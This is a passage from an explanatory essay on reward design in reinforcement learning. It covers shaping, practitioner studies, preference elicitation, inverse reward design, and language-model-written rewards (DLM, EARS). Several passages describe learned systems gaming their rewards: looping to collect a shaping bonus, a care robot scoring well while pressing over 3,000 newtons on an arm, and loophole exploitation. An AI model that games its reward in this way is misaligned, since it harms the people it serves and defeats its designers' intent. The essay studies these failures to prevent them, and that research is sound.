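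*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Knox) describes the usual process as a loop. The designer writes a candidate reward function, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy and looks at the behaviour. If it looks wrong, the designer changes the reward and trains again. The function is typically a weighted sum of attributes, such as progress, comfort and collisions for a car. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. For the first version, 15 had relied on intuition about how the system would learn, 15 had reused someone else's function and only 10 had started from a performance objective (respondents could give several answers).

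Finding good weights is hard even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After every change of weights, they saw the total reward each clip would earn. Five people had only this information. They changed their weights 50 times on average, but policies trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. The standard error, also 20 points, implies that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices. They made 44 changes on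 average and reached 63%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

These participants could make 50 changes in a sitting because nobody trained a policy between changes. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) reports that testing one reward function in a detailed simulation of the human body typically takes 12 to 72 hours of training. At that rate, 50 changes would take 25 to 150 days.

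Language models can now write reward functions and revise them based on how the trained policies perform. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these systems and finds that extra rounds of revision help less and less, probably because later rounds mainly adjust the weights in the reward function. High scores also didn't guarantee good behaviour. In a simulated care task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

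### Outcomes and methods

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give much the same advice in theirs. Knox illustrates the reason with a robot that should reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. Here are three candidate rewards, without discounting:

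- −1 for every step until the goal. The return is the travel time with a minus sign, so maximizing it is the same as doing the task.
- +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The robot can step away and back for ever, earning 1 every two steps, and never arrive.
- 0 for each step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. This works only if the designer is right about which steps lead to the goal, and it fails if someone moves the goal without updating the reward.

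Rewarding a particular method makes the designer's beliefs about how best to reach the goal part of the objective, including any mistaken ones. Rewarding the outcome leaves the system free to find a better method. The return then also measures something non-specialists can check, such as minutes of travel or the probability of winning.

An outcome reward may be too rare to learn from. A robot arm that earns a point only for pressing a button could make thousands of attempts without earning one. Sutton and Barto suggest putting hints into the initial policy or the initial value estimates, but practitioners more often put them into the reward. Sutton and Barto do this themselves in one example, where they add a bonus for exploring.

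### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding reward to speed up learning, not because the rewarded behaviour is valuable in itself. For example, the button-pressing arm might get a small reward for moving closer to the button. The system may then learn to collect the added reward instead of doing the task.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to the next state s′ then adds

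F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Suppose a system can circle through states A, B and C, which have potentials of 0, 1 and 2 because C is closest to the goal. With no discounting (γ = 1), one lap earns:

| Step | Naive progress bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 |
| C to A | 0 | −2 |
| Full lap | 2 | 0 |

The naive bonus rewards progress but doesn't penalize steps back. Fifty laps therefore earn the agent 100 points, which could easily exceed the reward for reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping subtracts on the last step of each lap everything it added on the first two.

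With discounting, the potentials of all the states in between still cancel. For a course of events that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps,

Σₜ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whichever route the system takes. Shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward for moves between states can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For instance, giving a milestone bonus only once stops a system from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the bonus can still change which course of events scores highest.

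It is easy to forget to give the final state a potential of 0, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) lists as a requirement for tasks that end. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a designer gives every other state a potential of −10. Each step before the last then adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward. If the final state has a potential of 0, finishing adds 10, which is exactly the discounted value of receiving 1 per step forever, so the system gains nothing by delaying. If the designer sets the final state to −10 as well, finishing adds only 1 and ends the shaping reward, so the shaping favors never finishing.

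The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly the system finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a grid with lava. The potential there is the remaining distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, with a minus sign. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward adds about 0.12. Stepping into the lava ends the run, which raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, so that step adds 0.5. Over a whole run, shaping adds the same total for dying as for reaching the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes them. But a system that has not yet learned to look far ahead may well try the lava first. That does no harm in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable for a system that learns on patients.

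Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms this kind of shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potentials to set each action's initial value estimate. Potential-based shaping is therefore another way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice about where to put hints. Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind the shaping results, such as a separate table entry for every state, which large neural networks don't have. *PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, using differences in estimated potential to decide which steps of a long task to credit.

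The guarantee applies to maximizing the whole return, so it doesn't cover bandits, which maximize only the immediate reward. Adding F changes what a bandit chooses, sometimes for the better. If Φ(s′) were the best return obtainable from s′, a bandit rewarded with r + F would choose as well as a full planner. Oralytics's penalty for sending too many messages is a crude correction of this kind. The penalty permanently changes the bandit's choices, so it needs as much scrutiny as the rest of the reward.

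### A test of expert designers

Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error reward design with a game called Hungry Thirsty. A simulated creature spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The true objective is the number of steps without hunger. A reward function assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The rewards [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, match the true objective exactly.

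A reward function is overfitted if it beats an alternative under the algorithm and settings used to design it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings. To test how easily this happens, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm, on 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by the true objective. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, the creature averaged about 94,000 hunger-free steps over 2,000 games at a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

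Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues ranked 107 reward functions under each of four algorithms. Five of the six pairwise correlations between the rankings were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. One function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, its scores were roughly 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller gap, as one would expect for a function picked as an extreme case.

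The detailed results also partly support the textbook advice. The best function at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Because every game lasts 200 steps, this function ranks policies by their number of hunger-free steps, just as [0, 0, 1, 1] does. When Booth and colleagues retested it 1,000 times at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the function that had originally ranked first there. At a higher learning rate, it did worse than the leading function, so an accurate reward isn't always the easiest to learn from.

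In the second half of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus. All but one participant shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the true objective. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions led to the correct optimal policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 people (53%) had failed to specify the task.

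The main cause was that 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, and most gave little thought to how rewards add up over time. One participant chose the sensible-looking values [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], under which the best policy is to drink forever and never eat, because the creature earns 0.3 per step for drinking at the water while hungry. If the food is nine steps away, and the creature gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps (about the average before thirst returns) and walks back thirsty, it earns roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water for the same time earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

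Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their reward functions, meaning that they had rejected a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is less worrying than it sounds, because participants could win the bonus by making one combination of reward, algorithm and settings work, so it was reasonable to tailor the reward to the algorithm. A better result with just one of the three algorithms was also enough to count as overfitting. When Booth and colleagues averaged over all three, the share was 46% (11 of 24).

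The 53% is harder to dismiss, because the reward was supposed to work for any placement of food and water. But the study had no comparison group that designed rewards another way, so it can't show that trial and error caused the mistakes. It also covered only one toy game, and each person had an hour and knew the true objective from the start. Professionals with months to work might do better, but they would also have many more than four numbers to set correctly.

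### When trial and error is defensible

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that is tuned to help the algorithm learn. Oralytics does this by training on R and evaluating the results with Q. A team can then tune the shaping freely, because it tests each change against a declared objective that stays fixed. Knox suggests keeping the shaping in a separate function and plotting both the shaped return and the true return during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return stays flat or falls, the system is earning more shaping reward without getting better at the task.

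The team can also use one discount factor, γ, to train the policy and another to judge it. A low γ may make learning more stable, but it gives less weight to later rewards. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward 23 seconds away to a tenth of its value.

Changing the stated objective is also defensible when the system's behaviour changes the designer's view of the task. People often recognise a requirement only after seeing it violated. For example, a designer who asks a robot to scratch an itch may not think to limit its force until it crushes an arm. It would then be unreasonable not to revise the objective, and Knox's sketch of good practice allows designers to return to any earlier step when they learn something new.

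In Booth and colleagues' survey, 7 of the 24 practitioners had changed a reward after seeing the system exploit a loophole, and 13 had changed one because learning had stalled. Only a loophole is evidence that the objective was wrong, so the team should fix stalled learning by changing the shaping or the algorithm. The two kinds of change can look the same in the code, so the team should write down its reason for each one.

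Watching a system's behaviour reveals only visible faults. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each robot had done its task. Their ratings correlated well with benchmark scores for simple manipulation (0.78) but poorly for care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force. Each round of iteration also requires running a new policy. Changing the algorithm midway through a clinical trial can ruin the results, so most of the iteration has to happen in simulations and pilot studies.

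### A separate reward for each environment

A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and their method then infers a common reward from these.

Suppose a robot should avoid passing close to a vase if the detour is short. The designer wants it to take a 3-metre detour in room 1 but not an 8-metre detour in room 2. With a penalty of 1 per metre travelled, any vase penalty above 3 works in room 1 and any below 8 works in room 2. The designer might enter 20 for the first room and 1 for the second. Their average, 10.5, would fail in room 2. The method instead infers from the behaviour each number produced that the true penalty is probably between 3 and 8.

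Formally, if the designer chose weights w for environment M, the method assumes that

P(w | θ, M) ∝ exp(β R(ξ; θ)),

where θ is a candidate for the true weights, ξ is the behaviour that w produces in M, and R(ξ; θ) is the reward of that behaviour under θ. A higher β means that the designer makes fewer mistakes. Multiplying these probabilities across environments, along with a starting probability for each θ, gives a distribution over the true weights, and the robot plans with its mean. The approach builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the goal and not as a definition of it.

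Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing a single reward for all of them at once. In one study, 30 people set rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people adjusted four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, separate design took 51.4% less time, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Separate design still led to less regret when the same inference step was applied to the single reward, so that step alone doesn't explain the advantage.

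In follow-up experiments on grid maps, the gains were smaller, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate design helped most when each map contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. When every map contained all five, it did about as well as joint design. Separate design also saved no significant time with three, seven or nine maps. It might therefore help little in Hungry Thirsty, because all four conditions can occur in every layout. But setting a reward for each layout would at least have made the experts look at the opposite corners.

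The participants were online workers who saw the desired path and only had to find weights that reproduced it, so the studies don't cover how designers work out what they want. The method also assumes that one set of weights suits every environment, but Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no single reward does. The inference would still return an answer in that case, so a team should run the combined reward in every original environment and check that it produces the behaviour the designer chose there.

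## Learning the reward from people

The people in Ratner and colleagues' studies still had to set numerical weights. With other methods, people provide something easier, such as a yes or no, a choice between two courses of events, an example of good behaviour or a request in ordinary language. An algorithm works out the reward from these answers. Researchers call this elicitation. Each method relies on an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want, and if that assumption is wrong, collecting more answers won't correct it.

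### Yes-or-no questions

A decision process with 10 states and 5 actions can need 50 separate rewards, and few people could put an exact number on any of them. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) showed that a planner can often manage without exact numbers. The method starts with a range for each reward and narrows the ranges by asking questions such as "Is this worth at least 6 points?" It stops when the remaining uncertainty hardly affects which policy to choose.

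Let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. Let f record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, so that the policy's expected return under reward r is r · f. The method then calculates three quantities:

R(f, r) = max_g (r · g − r · f)
MR(f) = max R(f, r) over all r in 𝓡
MMR = min_f MR(f)

R is the policy's loss compared with g, the best policy for r. MR is the policy's largest loss over all rewards in 𝓡. MMR, the minimax regret, is the smallest MR that any policy can guarantee.

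Suppose a clinic values a phone call at 5 points and knows only that a home visit is worth between 3 and 9. If it phones when a visit is worth 9, it loses 4 points. If it visits when a visit is worth 3, it loses 2, so visiting has the lower maximum regret. A planner who looked only at the worst possible value would phone, because 5 is more than 3.

Next, the clinic says whether a visit is worth at least 6 points. If it says yes, visiting is best whatever the exact value, so no more questions are needed. If it says no, the range shrinks to between 3 and 6. Phoning can then lose at most 1 point and visiting at most 2, so the clinic should phone unless the answer to another question shows otherwise.

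When there are many rewards, the method also has to choose which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier's rule multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy takes the corresponding action in the corresponding state, and does the same for the rival policy that would cause the most regret. It picks the reward with the highest result and asks about the middle of its range. This is better than always choosing the widest range, which wastes questions on situations that no sensible policy would reach.

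They tested this rule on 20 random decision processes with 50 rewards each. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained at the end. In a larger test, on allocating computing resources between two servers, the questions covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions.

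In these tests, a computer answered every question correctly from a known reward. A person who wrongly says that a visit is worth less than 6 points removes the true value from 𝓡, and the guarantee then covers only wrong values. The method also needs a good model of how each action changes the state.

People may also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. Suppose a doctor rates a referral highly because it leads to an operation. If the system already rewards the operation, it counts the same benefit twice. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem and suggest asking people to compare whole policies or summaries of what happened.

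### Choosing between two courses of events

A comparison asks which of two courses of events is better, without asking by how much. Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of the two courses, the model assumes that a person picks A with probability

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[G(A) − G(B)])).

When two options have equal returns, a person has a 50% probability of choosing either one, and when the returns differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher one is 73%. The algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

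Suppose a reward counts symptom-free days at 0.1 each and nights of bad sleep at −0.1 each. Treatment A brings 20 good days and 6 bad nights, while treatment B brings 16 good days and 2 bad nights. Both score 1.4, so the model predicts an even split. A patient then chooses B. The standard update changes each weight by

η × (1 − P) × (the feature's total in B − its total in A),

where P is the probability the model gave to the patient's choice and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, each weight changes by 0.01 × 0.5 × (−4) = −0.02. Good days are now worth 0.08 and bad nights −0.12. Treatment B scores 1.04 and A scores 0.88, so the model now gives B a probability of 54%.

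The update increased the penalty for bad nights and lowered the value of good days, although the patient may only hate sleeping badly. One comparison can't show whether the patient also values good days less. A second comparison, with the same good days but different nights, would help.

The model estimates how strong a preference is from how consistently people choose. If 73 of 100 patients choose B, it estimates that B is better by 1 point. The estimate would be the same if 73 patients were certain about B and 27 equally certain about A. Pooling answers from many people therefore makes disagreement look like indecision and hides the spread of opinion that the court-ride survey showed.

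Researchers also dispute what people compare when they watch short clips. Suppose a car gets a reward of −1 for each second of travel, to make it reach its destination quickly. Clip A shows the car driving towards the destination for 10 seconds, and clip B shows it driving away for the same time. Both clips earn −10, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will have no preference, but almost anyone would choose A.

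Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. If nothing is left to chance, the regret of a clip is

V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the best return still obtainable. Say both clips start 60 seconds from the destination. Clip A ends 50 seconds away, so its regret is −60 − (−10 − 50) = 0. Clip B ends 70 seconds away, and its regret is 20. In a small delivery game, the regret model described people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it produced better policies.

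The regret model is harder to use because V\* depends on the reward the algorithm is trying to learn. It also assumes that people can tell what the best continuation would be. A passenger can probably judge whether a car is getting closer to home, but a patient may not know whether a week of treatment was the best available.

The two models make identical predictions when people compare complete courses of events from the same starting point, because V\*(start) is then the same for both courses and V\*(end) is zero. Designers can therefore avoid the dispute by showing whole drives or whole treatments, though each comparison takes people longer.

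A learned reward can also look better than it is. Researchers usually train a system on the reward while people are still comparing its behaviour, then judge the reward by how well that system behaves. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) points out that the same reward may fail when a new system trains on it from scratch. This matters little to a team that keeps only the original system. A hospital that wants to reuse the reward elsewhere, or to audit it as a statement of the hospital's goals, should first train a new system on it.

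### Learning from examples

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, such as recordings of a skilled driver, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. It is useful when people can do a task more easily than they can describe it.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. The simplest is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) uses this fact in a proof. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and neither does potential-based shaping. Statisticians say that a reward is not identifiable when even unlimited data cannot determine which reward is correct.

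Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Two rewards that differ only in scale rank policies the same way everywhere. But two rewards can also rank policies the same way on every road in the recordings and differently on ice. If the driver has never driven on ice, the recordings don't show how much speed she would give up to avoid skidding.

Algorithms need an extra assumption to choose among the candidate rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people follow a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(G), where G is the trajectory's return, so they choose better trajectories more often but not always. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere unless the demonstrator behaves randomly. The inferred reward can still be wrong. For example, a nurse who never phones on Mondays may dislike Mondays, believe that nobody answers, or have a staff meeting, and each explanation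 implies a different reward.

At ARMMAN, the Indian charity that schedules calls to mothers, nobody could demonstrate a good schedule for thousands of women. The charity's staff did have a clear complaint. A reward of 1 for listening and 0 otherwise gave similar priority to mothers with very different risks of complications in pregnancy. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, developed a way to turn such complaints into demonstrations:

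1. A health expert says which group should receive fewer calls and which should receive more.
2. The program takes the record of past calls and, for each week, moves calls from randomly chosen mothers in the first group to mothers in the second.
3. It repeats this to produce several altered records, and treats them as an expert's schedules.
4. A learning algorithm called WHIRL starts with a reward of zero for every mother. It calculates each mother's Whittle index and the resulting chance of a call, then adjusts the rewards to make the altered records more likely.

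WHIRL learns a separate reward for each mother in each state. In a simulation with two people and one call per step, it reproduced the true policy more closely than two standard methods. The standard methods became unusable with more than six people, but WHIRL still came close to the true policy with 200. Jain and colleagues applied WHIRL to ARMMAN's 2021 records and reported outcomes that fit the health experts' goals significantly better.

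The altered schedules are not quite demonstrations, because no expert made them. An expert chose the groups, but the mothers within each group were picked at random. The data therefore contain no information about which of two high-risk mothers should get the last call.

The Whittle index also limits what any learned reward can achieve. Adding the same amount to a mother's reward in both states leaves her index unchanged, so only the difference between her rewards for listening and not listening affects the index. If calls are predicted to have no effect on a high-risk mother's listening, no reward can raise her index, and an expert who still wants her to get calls would have to reserve some for her.

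### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the true reward in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she forgets to mention it. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may drive into any lava it encounters.

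Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour they produce on the test map, such as the number of steps on grass. If her true weights are w, the method assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Ratner and colleagues later made the same assumption about designers, and a higher β again means fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule turns the assumption round:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

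P(w) is the probability of w before Alice writes anything. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over the behaviours that every other reward she could have written would produce. Without Z(w), a candidate that scored all behaviour highly would seem likely just because it scored Alice's behaviour highly.

Since the test map has no lava, φ̃ contains no steps on lava. Every weight for lava fits Alice's reward equally well, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as before. It learns much more about grass, which appears on the map.

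Z(w) is very hard to calculate exactly, because doing so requires solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either approximate it with a random sample of rewards or run inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces.

Knowing that a weight is uncertain helps only if the robot plans differently as a result. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. A short route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 10 steps and avoids it. The robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely. The short route then scores −16, −6 or +4, for an average of −6, and the detour always scores −10. A robot that plans with the average weight, as Ratner and colleagues' robot did, would take the short route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues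 instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score, which is the detour (−10 against −16).

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to one another. If designers happen to code an action's features as zero, the action scores zero under every candidate reward. The robot will choose it unless some alternative scores above zero under all of them. In the experiments, the best reference point was the average behaviour on the training map.

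A robot using this method entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better in a harder version, where it had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no direct indicator of lava. Its performance dropped when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to give lava one of those labels. The researchers chose or randomly generated the written rewards themselves, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

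A cautious robot also avoids good things that are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar situations. Caution also requires a safe default, but for a patient in septic shock, neither treating nor waiting is safe.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's reward and use people's comparisons to correct it, because learning a whole reward from comparisons requires collecting many of them. This seems sensible for hospitals and transport agencies, which often know most of what they want and need to find only a few omissions.

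### Requests in ordinary language

The Decision-Language Model (DLM) needs even less human input than a comparison, because a health worker only types a request, such as giving priority to older mothers. Verma and colleagues later replaced its final step with their adjudicator. In both versions, a language model writes candidate reward functions in a loop, and the results of simulated calls guide each new round. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model write two candidates per round and trained a policy on each. The simulator then showed how the weeks of engagement were divided between age, education and income groups, and the language model picked the candidate whose results best fit the request.

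Behari and colleagues ran two rounds for each of 16 requests, using records from 7,668 mothers. They judged the results with a reward function they wrote themselves for each request. On their scale, random calls score 0 and a policy trained on their own reward scores 1. The charity's default reward averaged 0.57, the language model's first attempts 0.87, and the full loop 0.93.

The reward functions can be wrong even though the scores are good. For the request about older mothers, the researchers' reward made a week of engagement worth 21 times as much for the oldest group as for others. The language model's first attempt made it worth about 1.7 times as much, and the loop moved it further from what the researchers intended, to 1.2 times. The score may not reflect such differences because a policy depends only on who ranks near the top of the list.

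Another request concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who relied on a phone belonging to their husband or family. The language model first included mothers who couldn't read or who took calls in the evening. After the simulation loop, it chose mothers who used their husband's phone and had also joined through certain organizations. Simulation can show what a reward does, but not what the health worker meant. Asking the health worker would have been quicker and more useful than running another round of simulation.

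### Comparing imagined events

Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method from September 2026, combines language models with comparisons. It needs no simulator or trial runs, which makes it attractive when running a bad policy would be slow or dangerous. An earlier paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, also asked people about events that had not happened, but it generated those events with a model learned from past data, whereas EARS doesn't model the environment.

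In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another asks it questions. They list possible objectives, discard those they can't measure with the available data, and write code to measure the rest. For each measure, they estimate the lowest and highest total it could reach over a whole course of events.

In the second stage, EARS generates courses of events by drawing a total for each measure at random from its range. One imagined pandemic might have few critical cases and long lockdowns, while another has many critical cases and short lockdowns. The two courses in a pair differ in at most two measures, to make the choice easier. EARS selects pairs that the reward functions consistent with earlier answers rank differently, much as Regan and Boutilier avoid questions that can't affect the policy. It then fits a weight to each measure.

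The developers tested EARS on three simulated tasks from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The tasks were setting lockdown rules over 192 steps, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes over 5,760 steps (20 days at one decision every five minutes), and controlling automated cars on a busy highway. Each task had two alternative goals, each with a known reward function.

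A second language model turned each known reward into a detailed description that included most of the trade-offs. EARS used a language model to answer its comparisons according to this description. Direct prompting instead gave a language model the same description and asked it to write the reward. The table shows how closely each method's reward agreed with the known reward, from 0 if their rankings of courses of events are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

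| Task and goal | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, with a penalty for tightening the rules when infections are low | Not clearly different from 0 | 0.32 |
| Lockdowns, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, to reduce health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, to reduce costs and deaths | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, for speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, for speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

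Detailed instructions failed to produce a well-aligned reward for three of the six goals. EARS greatly improved the result for one of them, the insulin goal based on health risks, but still did poorly on lockdowns and traffic with safe distances. With a less specific description, closer to what a stakeholder might write, EARS scored 0.85 on the same insulin goal, compared with 0.27 for direct prompting. On traffic with safe distances, EARS scored about zero, while direct prompting scored 0.27.

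The developers also tested EARS with answers generated from the known reward itself. With 2,000 noisy comparisons, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two lockdown goals, and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin goals. This suggests that the poor lockdown result in the table came largely from the description or from how the language model interpreted it. For example, the description mentions "very low" infection rates, while the formula sets the threshold at 0.5% of the population. The scores in this test may be somewhat too high, because the developers had to translate the known reward into EARS's measures and fitted the translation to the same courses of events they used for evaluation.

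Choosing the measures seems to matter as much as choosing the weights. When the developers skipped the first stage and used the raw data from the insulin simulator, the scores fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and from 0.71 to 0.07. A stakeholder who wants to check an EARS reward should begin with the list of measures, because comparisons in the second stage can't reveal an objective that the first stage left out.

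No human stakeholder took part in either stage. The developers say they don't know whether people could make sense of imagined events that may be physically impossible. EARS draws each total separately, so a health official could face a question about a pandemic with no infections and thousands of critically ill patients. The official may reasonably refuse to answer such a question, although a language model will answer it.

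The known rewards are also a poor substitute for what officials want. In the first lockdown goal, tightening the rules by one level when nobody is infected carries a 10-point penalty, the same as having the entire population critically ill for one step. Even perfect agreement with that formula would not show that a learned reward reflects what officials want. The developers also didn't train any policies on the learned rewards, so the scores measure how those rewards rank past behaviour, not what a system trained on them would do.

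### Goals or rewards

Direct tests can show which format suits people for expressing an objective. Rani and colleagues asked people without AI expertise to express an objective either as a goal (a description of the desired end state) or as rewards for particular states and actions. Participants also predicted what behaviour a given goal or reward would produce. The researchers expected goals to be easier. Participants strongly preferred goals but were about as accurate with rewards.

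This result is surprising because about half the experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that failed. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. Rani and colleagues used simple tasks with no randomness, and participants saw the behaviour they had to produce. Booth and colleagues' experts had to work out how rewards would add up over 200 steps with a random element. Rani and colleagues' study was also preliminary, and failing to find a difference between two formats is weaker evidence than showing that they work equally well.

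Rani and colleagues distinguish two mistakes that can occur in any format. An objective is underspecified if unintended behaviour would satisfy it equally well, and overspecified if a shorter description would have been enough. Overspecifying may prevent the system from finding a better solution, but underspecifying is more dangerous because the system can choose behaviour that nobody had considered, such as driving through lava.

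### Are stable preferences there to be found?

All these methods assume that people already have preferences and that the right question will reveal them, but there is good evidence that the question can change the answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons fit a chosen model, such as summed reward or regret. They showed some participants the quantities that the model uses, trained others to apply the model, and reworded the question for others. All three interventions had significant effects.

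The researchers see this as a way to get better data, and say it changes how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward. This fairly describes their experiments, because participants had learned the payoffs of a game and the researchers knew the right reward. In palliative care, nobody has a list of payoffs. If an interface teaches patients to count symptom-free days, their answers will become more consistent, but we can't tell whether the interface has clarified their view or replaced it.

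The court-ride surveys suggest that the same problem occurs outside a game. Answers seemed to depend on whether the question was about rides or money. Many respondents probably had a general sense that the programme should be fair but no prior view on which quantity to equalize.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences represent values poorly, because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it and people may hold values that they can't put on one scale. They also point out that rational choice theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. For example, a landlord's preference for tenants of one race can meet the theory's standard of consistency. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

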